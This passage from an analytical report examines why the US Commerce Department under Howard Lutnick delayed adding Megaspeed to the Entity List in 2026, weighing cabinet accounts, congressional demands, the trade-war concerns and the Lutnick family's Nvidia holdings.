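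At a meeting that followed, Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and White House officials pressed Lutnick and Kessler to act, "and they were refusing", a source told Caputo and Curi. This is the earliest dated occasion on which named cabinet members reportedly asked Commerce to act, without success. The account comes from one anonymous source, and Commerce did not immediately comment on it.

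### What Trump approved

Trump approved action at least three times in 2026, in May, in August and on 5 November, according to Caputo and Curi's sources. The sources did not say that he ordered Megaspeed to be put on the Entity List each time.

Officials were arguing about both listing Megaspeed and imposing wider controls on advanced chips reaching Chinese users. The wider controls might mean listing several data centre companies, changing the rules on sales and rentals, or stopping particular deals. The Oval Office story switches between the two measures, referring in different places to a crackdown, "the export controls" and "the export limit".

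The sources said only that in May Trump approved action against suspected diversions of Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed was presumably one of the targets, since that month's memo dealt with the company or its former executive. The August approval is the least detailed of the three, because Axios gives only the month and doesn't mention a meeting, who took part or what was said.

The approval of 5 November is much better described. Trump authorised a crackdown on "companies" suspected of diverting chips. Bessent had complained about Megaspeed in particular earlier that day, so the crackdown very likely included listing Megaspeed. But no account describes Trump approving that listing by itself on any of the three dates.

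The wider argument went beyond the Entity List to Oracle, the American software and cloud company. Rogelberg relays a New York Times report that Trump officials approached Oracle about cancelling a $7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, a Chinese internet group. Kessler said that Lutnick had issues with a cancellation, which would have halted the shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Lutnick reportedly said he did not understand the rush. Action against either the Oracle deal or Megaspeed would not have affected the other.

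It is also unclear how much of the delay after May and August was Trump's own doing. The sources describe Commerce Secretary Lutnick repeatedly stalling after Trump had made a decision. But if Lutnick met Trump alone and changed Trump's mind, Commerce may have been doing what the President wanted for some of that time. Axios called Trump "the ultimate decider". If he wanted the rule published, he could have asked why it hadn't appeared, but none of these reports describes him doing so.

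### The meetings of 5 November

On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, Lutnick met Bessent, Hegseth, Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in the Situation Room. Bessent asked Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List.

Anonymous sources gave three versions of Lutnick's answer. In the Situation Room story, he stammers, says he doesn't know and promises to look into it. In the Oval Office story, he appears to agree with the others, then mutters that he needs to check with the President. In the version from Swanson and Mickle's sources, he replies that Commerce could now move quickly to restrict Megaspeed.

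All three could come from one conversation, but Lutnick sounds evasive in Axios and almost cooperative in The New York Times. The word "now" in the Times account suggests that some obstacle was gone, though the sources did not say what it had been. One of Axios's sources called the promise to look into it "bullshit", because Lutnick had been resisting action since he got the memo. If he did have the memo, it is hard to believe that he had no idea why Megaspeed was still off the list. He may not have wanted to give his reasons in front of four colleagues who disagreed with him.

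Only Caputo and Curi describe what happened next. Someone in the room proposed settling the matter that day, and around five o'clock the group went to the Oval Office. Trump called Elon Musk, who supported Rubio, Bessent, Greer and Hegseth. Lutnick, the only one opposed, warned that the controls would start a trade war with China. The others replied that China was already doing what he feared. Trump said, "Let's get it done."

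Outside the Oval Office, Lutnick offered to develop some options and come back. The others told him that Trump had already decided and that he should carry out the decision. When Axios published the story six days later, Commerce had still not acted.

Whether Lutnick's offer to develop options was a stalling tactic depends on what Trump had approved. If Trump had approved listing Megaspeed, there were no options left to develop, and the offer was a way to delay. If he had approved a crackdown on an unspecified number of companies, somebody still had to work out which companies and under what rules, which would normally be Commerce's job. The officials in the room took the offer as stalling. They had some reason to after what happened in May and August, but they and Lutnick may have left with different ideas of what Trump had agreed to.

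Commerce denies that Bessent confronted Lutnick. "This is false. Secretary Bessent and Secretary Lutnick had no such conversation," its spokesperson Kristen Eichamer told Curi and Caputo. She repeated the denial for the Oval Office story but would not immediately comment on its other allegations, including the meeting with Trump, his three approvals and the resistance inside Commerce. Commerce has denied only that conversation. It did not tell Axios that it had been ready to list Megaspeed, or that nobody had asked it to.

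A flat denial from a named official deserves some weight against unnamed sources. Bessent and Lutnick also both wanted the Treasury job during Trump's transition and have since clashed over trade policy, so sources close to either man might tell the story in his favour.

Still, two newsrooms reported the exchange, and Bessent did not deny it when he had an easy opportunity on CNBC. He said instead, "We don't repeat conversations in the Situation Room," Rogelberg reported, which suggests that the conversation took place. The two men probably argued about Megaspeed that day, but their exact words are much less certain, particularly where the source was not in the room.

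### The delay becomes public

The Financial Times reported the delay on 10 November, two days after Nvidia disclosed that Jensen Huang had been involved with Alice Huang. *英媒：美国当局尚未将与所谓“中国间谍”有关联的公司列入黑名单* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, summarises the report in Chinese. A single source said that Commerce had been trying for two months to delay new additions to the list, and that its representatives insisted they needed more information about the companies. The Financial Times said it was unclear whether Megaspeed was one of the candidates.

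The source was therefore describing how Commerce handled new listings in general. The delay still affected Megaspeed, because Commerce was not adding any companies to the list. But the two-month figure is not evidence that anyone had formally proposed adding Megaspeed in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) noted that the company was still not on the list on the day of the report.

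The Axios stories appeared the next day, and Jensen Huang resigned the day after that. On 13 November Bessent said on CNBC that Treasury, "War", USTR and State had favoured listing Megaspeed "for months". "There was coordination," he added, but Commerce was responsible for the listing, and the interviewer would have to ask Commerce about its internal processes. Catalini and Rugaber (2026) called this "an unusually public rebuke" in their Associated Press report, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*.

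The interview is the best evidence of a delay. Bessent spoke under his own name and was in a position to know what at least his own department had wanted. He confirmed that other agencies had disagreed with Commerce about Megaspeed for some time. He did not confirm the three approvals, mention a vote, or explain why Commerce had waited.

Bessent did say that he was frustrated, but his complaint about China getting chips above the H100 does not fit the administration's policy very well. As Caputo and Curi pointed out, Trump had agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China in exchange for a 25 per cent tariff. Bessent may have misspoken, or he may have meant chips that reach China without the government's permission. Either way, his remark was about the wider controls on which chips China may have, and it does not show that Trump had ordered the listing of Megaspeed.

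Commerce did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, Axios or Fortune after the interview. The day before, Megaspeed had said it took its duty to comply with American export law "extremely seriously".

Rogelberg reported at the time that Lutnick had agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December. Semblen's *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports* gives a later date, 17 December, which Lutnick announced on 2 December after talk of a Senate subpoena. Senators will be able to ask him at the hearing about the conversation his spokesperson denied.

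### How long the delay lasted

Press reports give at least four lengths for the delay, from two months to more than a year. The figures differ partly because they measure different things.

| Length | Who gave it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | One unnamed source of the Financial Times | Commerce putting off new additions in general |
| "For months" | Bessent, on the record | Four agencies favouring a Megaspeed listing |
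| About a year | Axios's unnamed sources | Officials pressing Commerce to act on Megaspeed |
| More than a year | Axios's review of the Federal Register | No additions of any company to the list |

The longest figure, from Curi and Caputo, is the most reliable because anyone can check it in the Federal Register. But it measures a halt that affected every candidate and would have kept Megaspeed off the list whether or not Commerce was considering the company.

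The figure of about a year refers to Megaspeed, but it comes from anonymous critics of Lutnick and is counted from a vague point in autumn 2025. Bessent said "for months" on the record but gave no starting date. The phrase could describe a period beginning in May 2026, when the memo circulated and cabinet members reportedly began to press Lutnick together. It could also describe one beginning the previous autumn, though someone who had waited a whole year would probably have said "a year" instead of "months".

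The two-month figure is the hardest to explain. If Commerce had added nobody since the previous autumn, it is unclear why a source would date the delay only from September. One guess is that officials from other departments began a new push for listings around then, after Trump's reported August approval, and that the source was counting from Commerce's first excuse. The source may equally have joined the discussions in September and described only what he or she had seen.

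The best-supported estimate of Megaspeed's delay seems to be about six months, from the meeting after the May memo to the listing on 23 November. The start date comes from anonymous sources, but they describe a specific meeting with named participants, and their account matches what Bessent said publicly. Only 18 days passed between Trump's approval on 5 November and the listing, which is not long for a rule that names seven companies. The complaint against Commerce is therefore mostly about the summer and early autumn, which the sources cover least.

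### Whether four agencies made a majority

Bessent's four agencies, which sound like a clear majority, are those of the four officials who took the same side in the Situation Room: Bessent himself, Hegseth, Greer and Rubio. He may have been describing who agreed with him in the cabinet rather than how a committee would vote.

USTR has no seat on the End-User Review Committee, so it cannot vote there, though its support may matter to the President. The summary line of a later version of the Associated Press story, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), names only Treasury, State and Defense.

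That leaves two certain votes, State and Defense, and a possible third from Treasury. If Commerce voted against, the result would depend on whether Treasury took part and on the vote of Energy, the remaining regular member:

| Does Treasury vote? | Energy's vote | Votes for listing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | For | 4 of 5 | Majority |
| Yes | Against | 3 of 5 | Majority |
| No | For | 3 of 4 | Majority |
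| No | Against | 2 of 4 | Tie, so the case goes to more senior officials |

Commerce loses in three of these cases. In the fourth it gains time, though the case could eventually reach Trump, who, if Axios's sources are right, favoured action.

It is uncertain whether Treasury would have had a vote. Curi and Caputo write that the committee "consults" Treasury when appropriate, which sounds as if Treasury has no vote, but under the published procedure Treasury is a member in those cases. Bessent did not say whether his department took part as a member or only gave its views.

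Energy's position is also unclear. According to Sputnik's summary of the Financial Times article, State, Energy and the Pentagon all opposed listing Megaspeed. This contradicts Bessent on two of the three departments, and it contradicts Axios, which described the same article as saying that several agencies were pushing for the listing. Sputnik's version looks like a translation error. If the original article said that the three departments favoured the listing, they would have made up a majority of the four regular members without Treasury. But Sputnik's garbled summary is not enough evidence to establish how many departments were in favour.

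None of these accounts mentions a formal vote on Megaspeed. Reporters sometimes learn of such decisions, as Stan's June report on DeepSeek shows, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that the committee had not voted on Megaspeed by the time Bessent spoke.

How much of the delay was Commerce's fault depends on whether the committee had already approved the listing. If it had, Commerce was delaying a decision that had already been made. If the committee had not voted, State or Defense could have proposed Megaspeed at any time, and departments that had wanted a listing "for months" without proposing one would share some of the blame.

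*Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) reported that Commerce added Megaspeed to the list on 23 November. The committee's rules require a decision before an addition, so someone must have made one by then. The date of that decision would show which of the two it was.

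## The case for listing Megaspeed at once

The officials who wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List argued for it mostly in private. Members of Congress made much of the case in public, nearly all of them in November 2026. They argued that Commerce had enough facts to call the company a risk and did not need proof of smuggling. They also argued that only a listing would reach all of Megaspeed's suppliers. In their view, each month without one gave the company time to buy and hide more chips, and gave other dealers reason to think they could do the same.

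### Risk instead of proof

In a letter of 17 November, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) described the Entity List as covering parties "reasonably believed to be involved in, or pose a significant risk of," conduct against American interests. Because a significant risk is enough, Commerce could list Megaspeed without first settling whether any chip had gone to China, and it did so on 23 November.

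Commerce could probably have made the same finding in May, unless it learned something important that autumn. The Financial Times's source said Commerce representatives wanted more information about the companies. But it is hard to see what they learned between 10 and 23 November, during a political scandal, that they could not have learned over the summer.

Such a low standard can ruin a lawful company. Much of Megaspeed's business may have been legally renting servers to Alibaba. No court reviews the evidence before a listing, landlords and suppliers leave quickly, as DayOne did, and a single department can block a company's removal.

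Supporters of a prompt listing can answer that the government can later take a company off the list but cannot get chips back from China. They can add that Megaspeed knew where its servers were and could have shown them to inspectors. Megaspeed says it did so in 2025, but BIS has not published its inspectors' findings. The case for listing was much weaker than its supporters suggest if the inspectors accounted for all the servers, but even a month's delay is difficult to defend if some were missing.

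For this reason, the most useful request from Congress may be a little-noticed one from the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they asked the administration to preserve its records of "inventory verifications" in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and elsewhere.

### The warning signs

A year before the scandal, Cotton (2025) had listed many of the warning signs in a letter to Lutnick, drawing on a New York Times report. Megaspeed had begun receiving billions of dollars' worth of American chips after a US company met one of its executives, a former reporter for Chinese state media. Megaspeed's orders made up nearly 2 per cent of the US company's worldwide data centre sales in a year, and some had gone through a subsidiary of Inspur. Megaspeed's chief executive by then, James Tan, lived in Shanghai, and staff in its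 near-empty offices said they rarely saw the executives. US officials had found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a data centre in Malaysia.

Most of these facts also fit a legal business. A rental company with Chinese customers might well have executives in Shanghai, and chips may sit in boxes because a building is not ready. The chips were in Malaysia when the officials saw them. Cotton also called 7Road, Megaspeed's former parent, "government-owned", but the public evidence does not establish that.

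One of his warning signs now has a possible innocent explanation. He wrote that Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia once Malaysia and Singapore began cracking down on smuggling, implying that the crackdown had scared the company off. But Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list that June, which may be why the orders stopped.

Still, the legal question was whether the facts together gave reasonable cause to see a significant risk. It seems enough that a new company with unclear ownership had bought billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips and that some of them were sitting unused. BIS had listed the four NetForward companies on risk alone the month before Cotton wrote.

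### Suppliers other than Nvidia

Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed bound only Nvidia, while a listing binds every American company (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*). This mattered because Speedmatrix was still ordering from Aivres a month after Nvidia's refusal.

Commerce could also have written to individual suppliers to require a licence for sales to Megaspeed. Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee also asked whether business interests had influenced a refusal to require such licences. Letters would have spared Megaspeed the public stigma of a listing, but Commerce would have had to know every supplier.

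A more serious objection is that a listing restricts what Megaspeed can buy but does little about who rents the servers it already has. Even Bessent, who said on CBS shortly before the listing that Treasury and other departments had "pushed for it", added that a new measure against remote access "may be more important" (Mollman, 2026, *John Kennedy Jokes Bessent, Lutnick Could 'Stab Each Other' Over Nvidia Chip*). Supporters can reply that Commerce could have done both, and that a company with fewer new chips has fewer to rent out. This is right, but it makes the listing one useful measure among several, and some of Lutnick's critics were claiming more than that.

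### Time to buy, move or rename

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Commerce of suspending its investigation and so "enabling Megaspeed to continue to acquire advanced AI chips". Her argument works better against the failure to list Megaspeed than against the suspension, because an open investigation would not by itself have stopped any sales, whereas a listing would have made the seller apply for a licence.

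Megaspeed could also use the delay to move chips it already had. But a prompt listing carries a similar danger, because it doesn't confiscate anything. If Commerce lists a suspect before investigators have finished, the suspect may destroy documents or ship servers out of reach.

Listing Megaspeed in 2026 might have shown the company how seriously Washington took the case, but it could not have alerted the company to the case, which it already knew about by the summer of 2025. According to Singapore's home affairs ministry, BIS inspected Megaspeed on 24 June 2025 with Alice Huang present, and Singaporean police interviewed her separately the same day (EconoTimes, *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales*, 2026). Nvidia cut the company off that month.

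The objection that a new company can easily replace a listed one is harder to answer. Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days in 2023, so a new company with a clean record might not have waited long either. Commerce can reduce the problem by listing several names at once. In November it named seven companies and gave 7Road International as an alias of two of them, Bot Mutiny reported.

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican who chairs the House subcommittee with jurisdiction over BIS, backed a broader measure, the Affiliates Rule, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, Colleagues Commend Trump Administration's Closure of BIS Loophole*. The rule borrows the Treasury's longstanding approach to subsidiaries. But it was suspended for nearly all of the delay, so BIS would have had to find and name each subsidiary. Even in force, the rule would not have covered a new company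 belonging to a friend or a hidden shareholder.

A listed company can change its name more easily than it can rebuild a data centre business. Megaspeed had long leases and customers who had agreed to large deposits, and a successor would need new contracts for all of this. A smuggler needs little more than a warehouse and a willing supplier. A listing is therefore likely to do more damage to such a company's rental business, which was largely legal, than to any smuggling. Supporters of a prompt listing did not really address this, though they could argue that a smuggler who has to start again every few months will move fewer chips.

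### What other dealers might conclude

Anyone reading the Federal Register in 2026 could see that Commerce was adding no one to the Entity List. Other dealers in restricted chips could reasonably conclude that the department was distracted, or that a well-connected company could negotiate its way out of being listed.

Members of Congress were worried about enforcement well before the Megaspeed scandal. In February 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga opened a hearing by citing a Reuters report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). At another hearing on 14 July, members of both parties pressed Kessler over the stalled Entity List, Legis1 reported. Kessler called his enforcement unit overburdened and defended a request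 for another $215 million.

None of this shows that the delay encouraged anyone. If the report is right, DeepSeek's suppliers probably obtained their chips before or early in the halt, when BIS had recently been adding companies. Dealers may also fear prison more than a trade blacklist. The usual reply is that prosecutions are slow, and the Megaspeed case supports this, since two years of investigation had produced no charges.

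Commerce's approach to legal sales further complicated the message. On 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to China, Reuters reported that the department had cleared Nvidia chip sales to Chinese companies, according to Raw Story's *GOP lawmakers zero in on Lutnick as classified memo raises explosive questions* (2026). In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal complained that some approved buyers had no physical presence at their listed addresses. Licensed sales at least give the government a record of the buyer, but a dealer who saw Commerce approve such buyers might not have been much deterred by the listing of one company in Singapore. Deterrence has the least evidence of all the arguments for listing Megaspeed at once.

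### What Congress asked for

Few of the congressional demands were for a listing. Wyden and Neal, the senior Democrats on the two tax-writing committees, were mainly investigating the tariff on chips sold to China, and mentioned Megaspeed as a further reason for concern. Representative Brian Mast and two other Republican chairmen wanted testimony and wanted Congress to pass four bills, including the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026).

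The responses below are those reported by early December 2026.

| Date | Who asked | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | Cotton (Republican) | Investigate Megaspeed, including its ownership | Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 |
| 11 November 2026 | Warren and Coons (Democrats) | Preserve records, confirm by 17 November and brief Congress | None reported |
| 12 November 2026 | Wyden and Neal (Democrats) | Preserve records on chip tariffs, export licences and contacts with Nvidia | None reported |
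| 12 November 2026 | Moolenaar, Mast and Crawford (Republicans) | Appearances by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's lawyer Tim Teter, and Kessler | Huang testified privately to two House committees |
| 16 November 2026 | Cantwell (Democrat) | Stop advanced chips from reaching companies with ties to China | Commerce listed Megaspeed a week later |
| 17 November 2026 | Raskin, Meeks and Kamlager-Dove (Democrats) | Documents from Cantor Fitzgerald, the Lutnick family's firm, by 1 December | None reported |
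| 19 November 2026 | Meeks and Kamlager-Dove (Democrats) | Answers from Lutnick about Nvidia's influence on the investigation, by 1 December | A press statement from BIS |
| November 2026 | Kennedy (Republican) | Testimony under oath from Lutnick and Bessent | Lutnick agreed to a hearing on 17 December |

Cantwell came closest to getting what she asked for, but Trump had reportedly approved a crackdown 11 days before her letter. In its statement, BIS said only that it enforces its rules "strictly by the book" and "aggressively across the board", according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). It did not address the questions in the letter.

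Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, told Fox News that Lutnick "had the power" to put Megaspeed on the Entity List "and he did not do that", Raw Story reported. Senator John Kennedy went further on NBC, saying that Commerce appeared to have "knowingly allowed this to happen". He stressed the word "appears" and, as Mollman noted, gave no specific evidence.

The letters from November 2026 rely heavily on the same newspaper and Axios stories, so they add political weight to the accusation of delay but little new evidence. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats claim that the delay may have let billions of dollars' worth of chips be "diverted to or accessed by" Chinese entities, but this combines smuggling with remote access, and much of the remote access was legal.

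Some members of Congress had tried to fix the listing process before most of them had reason to consider Megaspeed. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) voted 44 to 0 for a bill by the Republican Ann Wagner to speed up listing decisions. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supported the bill and said it would require the End-User Review Committee to vote within 30 days and attach a presumption of denial to the resulting listings. The group also supported a bill by Huizenga and Sydney Kamlager-Dove to post more export control officers abroad.

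The committee already has 30 days to vote once its chair circulates a proposal. Wagner's bill, which would require a vote within 30 days, would help if that period began when a department submits the proposal. A voting deadline would not help if the committee had already approved listing Megaspeed and Commerce was delaying the rule.

Congress had more trouble getting Lutnick to explain himself. He had agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, but on 1 December Kennedy told reporters that Lutnick "is no longer willing" to appear, and Kennedy said he would vote to subpoena him, according to Raw Story's *GOP senator threatens Howard Lutnick for ditching testimony amid spiraling scandal* (2026). Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, called the refusal "troubling and potentially telling", told Commerce to keep its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed, and summoned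 Kessler.

The next day Lutnick agreed to a closed-door interview, according to *Lutnick agrees to closed-door Senate banking committee interview* (Zimmermann, 2026). The committee subpoenaed him anyway, and he accepted the public hearing on 17 December, according to *Senate banking committee subpoenas Howard Lutnick* (Carter, 2026).

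## The case for waiting, and other explanations of the delay

Lutnick's critics have given their side at length, but Commerce has never publicly explained why it waited. There is a reasonable case for waiting. By the summer of 2026, Nvidia had been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for a year, and the Justice Department was running a criminal investigation. Commerce was also expected to issue a rule on rented chips that would reach far more data centres than one listing could. Adding Megaspeed to the Entity List would therefore have changed fairly little, and it might have done a lot of harm if China had responded by restoring restrictions it had suspended under the trade truce.

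No Commerce official seems to have made this argument in full. Some parts of it have no known author in the department at all.

### Commerce's own words

Commerce denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick, insisted that it enforced its rules, and joined the Justice Department in describing the criminal case. It did not give a reason for leaving Megaspeed off the list in any of these statements. The possible explanations either come from unnamed sources or are arguments that a defender of Commerce could make from the public facts.

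| Reason for waiting | Who gave it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce needed more information about the candidates | Commerce representatives, according to one unnamed source | 10 November 2026 |
| A listing would worsen the trade war with China | Lutnick, according to several unnamed sources | 11 and 12 November |
| Washington wanted good relations before a trip to China | Lutnick, according to a television report | 14 November |
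| Prosecutors had a criminal case | Nobody, as a reason for waiting | The two departments described the case on 17 November |
| Nvidia had already stopped selling | Nobody, as a reason for waiting | The two departments gave the date on 17 November |
| A wider rule would do more than one listing | Nobody in Commerce, as a reason for waiting | BIS released the rule on 15 November |

Commerce officials reportedly made only the arguments about information and about China, so those arguments are the best guide to what the department was thinking.

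### The trade war with China

Lutnick resisted action against Megaspeed because he feared escalating the trade war, according to Curi and Caputo's sources. Rogelberg cites a New York Times report that Lutnick made the same argument to senior White House officials and insisted on talking to Trump about China's access to American chips. EconoTimes' *Bessent challenges Lutnick over delays in Mega Speed export curbs* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg Television report, adds that Lutnick wanted to keep relations good ahead of a possible trip in November.

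These sources are mostly hostile to Lutnick, which makes them more believable on this point, because fear of a trade war is a respectable motive and people who wanted to damage him could have given the press a worse one. Commerce was also holding off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List at the time, which fits this explanation.

That fear may not have been justified. Bessent and Jamieson Greer had led the trade talks with China in 2025, so they had as much to lose as anyone if the truce collapsed, and both reportedly wanted Megaspeed listed. They probably understood what Beijing would tolerate at least as well as Lutnick did, though he may have seen a danger they missed. All seven companies that Commerce eventually listed were also outside China, but Beijing could still have taken offence because one of them, Apex, belongs to Alibaba.

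The timing of the listing gives Lutnick's argument some support. On 16 November, *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a report that he was expected to fly with Trump that week to a meeting with Xi Jinping, China's leader, at the APEC summit. Commerce listed Megaspeed the following Monday, which is consistent with waiting for the summit to pass.

But on 15 November, just before the trip, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips anywhere in the world, a far bigger provocation than listing a Singapore data centre company. BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. That is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own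 rule. It may have been sharing the credit, but the wording reads more like Commerce telling Beijing, and perhaps the chip industry, to blame the Treasury and the Council instead.

If the second reading is right, Lutnick may have been as worried about a trade war in November as he was in May, and the White House had stopped listening. The listing doesn't show whether he was right to worry, because by 23 November the scandal had made it very damaging politically to leave Megaspeed off the list, and the administration might have accepted a risk that it would have been sensible to avoid in June.

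### The criminal case

A criminal investigation can be a good reason to keep quiet about a suspect. Investigators may want shipments to continue so that they can follow them. A listing can also frighten off suppliers and employees who might have become witnesses, and it publishes part of the government's theory before prosecutors are ready.

Most of these arguments are weak in Megaspeed's case, because the company already knew about the investigation and the sentence or two of explanation that BIS usually gives would have revealed very little. The better argument is that waiting lets investigators follow shipments, but doing so here would mean that the government knowingly let restricted chips leave for China for a year, and nobody has suggested that it did.

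Grand jury secrecy may have caused Commerce more trouble. Prosecutors generally can't share grand jury evidence with another department for a non-criminal purpose without a court's permission. Commerce might therefore have lost access to the best new evidence about Megaspeed once the Justice Department took over. That would make Commerce's reported request for more information less of an excuse than it sounds. But BIS had gathered its own evidence before the handover, and Lutnick reportedly also had an intelligence memo.

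Listing a company can also help prosecutors, because a supplier who then ships to it without a licence can hardly claim not to have known the buyer was a problem. Commerce can use a listing as leverage too, as it did with ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer. It listed ZTE in March 2016, while federal investigators were still looking into the company's sales to Iran. It then granted temporary licences in return for cooperation, and removed ZTE a year later, after the company agreed to plead guilty.

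The case of Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese maker of memory chips, complicates the argument for early listing. Commerce listed the company in October 2018, a few days before prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging it with stealing trade secrets from the American company Micron. A judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. The acquittal did not make the listing a mistake, because Commerce had based it on a different concern, the threat to American suppliers of military chips. But the case shows that a company can spend years on the list before a court acquits it.

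Commerce has listed companies during criminal cases before, and it did so again with Megaspeed. Revell reported that Commerce listed the company on 23 November, six days after the two departments confirmed that the criminal investigation was still open. If the investigation had been the obstacle, something in it should have changed that week, but neither department has mentioned a change.

EconoTimes reported that the Justice Department asked Commerce for the Megaspeed case, but no outlet has reported that prosecutors also asked Commerce to delay a listing. They might have done so privately, but Commerce would have had strong reason to mention the request in November, when many in Washington were demanding to know why Lutnick had waited.

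### Seventeen defendants and an 18-fold increase

Commerce pointed to its enforcement record rather than explaining the delay. In the joint statement of 17 November, Commerce and the Department of Justice said that under the Trump administration prosecutors had charged 17 defendants, in six investigations, over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. They also said that Commerce's monetary penalties had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration.

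The figure of 17 counts people charged, not people convicted, and the "billions" are what prosecutors allege. The authorities had charged nobody in the Megaspeed smuggling case, so it accounts for none of the 17. Still, six investigations into chip smuggling in under two years are some evidence that the administration had not lost all interest in the subject.

The penalties are harder to assess. The figure covers all export control cases, so it includes fines unrelated to AI chips or China. The departments didn't give the two totals or say which years they were comparing. Under Biden, BIS fined Seagate, an American disk drive maker, $300 million in April 2023 for selling to Huawei. If Commerce was comparing the totals for the two administrations, eighteen times that fine alone would be $5.4 billion. It may instead have been comparing single years or average penalties, and one or two very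 large settlements can change either a lot. Until Commerce publishes the totals, the figure is close to useless as a measure of how hard it was trying.

Even if both figures are sound, they are not relevant to the complaint. Bessent and the others were saying that Commerce had stopped using the Entity List, not that the government prosecuted too few smugglers. Commerce made no additions to the list in the year before it listed Megaspeed.

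The enforcement record fits fairly well with the idea that the department feared a trade war. Fining an American exporter or arresting a smuggler in Texas is unlikely to cause much of a quarrel with Beijing, whereas a listing names foreign companies in the Federal Register. A department that wanted to look tough without provoking China might have produced about this mix of record penalties and no listings.

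### Nvidia's refusal to sell and the wider rule

Nvidia's June 2025 decision not to sell to Megaspeed made a listing less urgent, though other suppliers could still sell to the company. Speedmatrix's reported purchases end in February 2026, three months before the intelligence memo. If the purchases really had stopped by February, a listing in May would have blocked less than Lutnick's critics assume. But the records may simply end there, and Commerce has not said that it checked.

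A wider rule has an advantage over a listing, because a listed company can start again under a new name. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process who said Commerce was finishing such a rule. The outlet suggested the rule could help the department answer its critics.

The rule that came out is broad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. It also requires one for sending advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. From 19 November, when the rule took effect, any seller shipping such chips to Megaspeed in those countries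 would have needed a licence even if Commerce had never listed the company.

So the wider rule probably did more than the listing, but that doesn't mean Commerce had to wait for it. The department issued the two eight days apart, which shows that it could do both, and the listing took much less work. If BIS is right that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, it also seems unlikely that Lutnick would have held back a listing for the sake of his rivals' project.

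Bessent wasn't entirely consistent about this either. On 15 November, the day BIS released the rule, he told Fox News that Congress didn't need to pass a new law on chips. "We have all the rules we need. We just need them enforced," he said, as Stanciuc reported. He may have been including the new rule.

### Nvidia's access to Lutnick

Critics suspect that Lutnick was protecting Nvidia. The company had been lobbying the administration to keep the Chinese market open, and especially to allow sales of the H200, arguing that this would keep China dependent on American technology. EconoTimes reported that Jensen Huang once said in public, "Howard is the person I talk to most in the administration." Huang added that Lutnick had been the first to learn of a partnership Huang was announcing that day.

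This is good evidence that Nvidia had the access to Lutnick that lobbying requires, but it does little to show that Nvidia influenced the decision on Megaspeed. Every commerce secretary talks to the heads of large American companies, and Trump made the final decisions on chip exports. None of the published accounts describes Nvidia asking Lutnick to keep Megaspeed off the list.

Nvidia's interest was also mixed. It had already given up Megaspeed as a customer, so a listing would have cost it few direct sales. But a public finding that one of its largest Asian customers was a diversion risk would have embarrassed the company and strengthened the case for restricting the many other data centres in the region that buy its chips. Nvidia could reasonably have preferred no listing, even if it cared little about Megaspeed itself.

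The larger difficulty is that Commerce stopped adding anyone to the Entity List. In September 2025 it added Turkish and Indian traders suspected of supplying Russia. Nvidia's lobbying might explain leniency towards a customer, but it doesn't explain why those listings stopped, and the truce with China doesn't explain it very well either. Part of the halt may have a more ordinary cause, such as the overstretched staff that Kessler described to Congress.

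### The Lutnick family's Nvidia shares

The most serious accusation is that Lutnick had a family interest in the delay. He ran the brokerage Cantor Fitzgerald until he joined the cabinet in February 2025, and then transferred his stake to trusts that benefit his adult children. House Judiciary Committee Democrats wrote in their letter to his son Brandon, the firm's chairman, that Cantor reportedly held more than 3.5 million Nvidia shares at that point, worth over $1.3 billion. They added that Cantor cut its holding by roughly 49 per cent while officials were looking into Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. They said Lutnick's obstruction "propped up" Nvidia's share price for months, sparing Cantor devastating losses.

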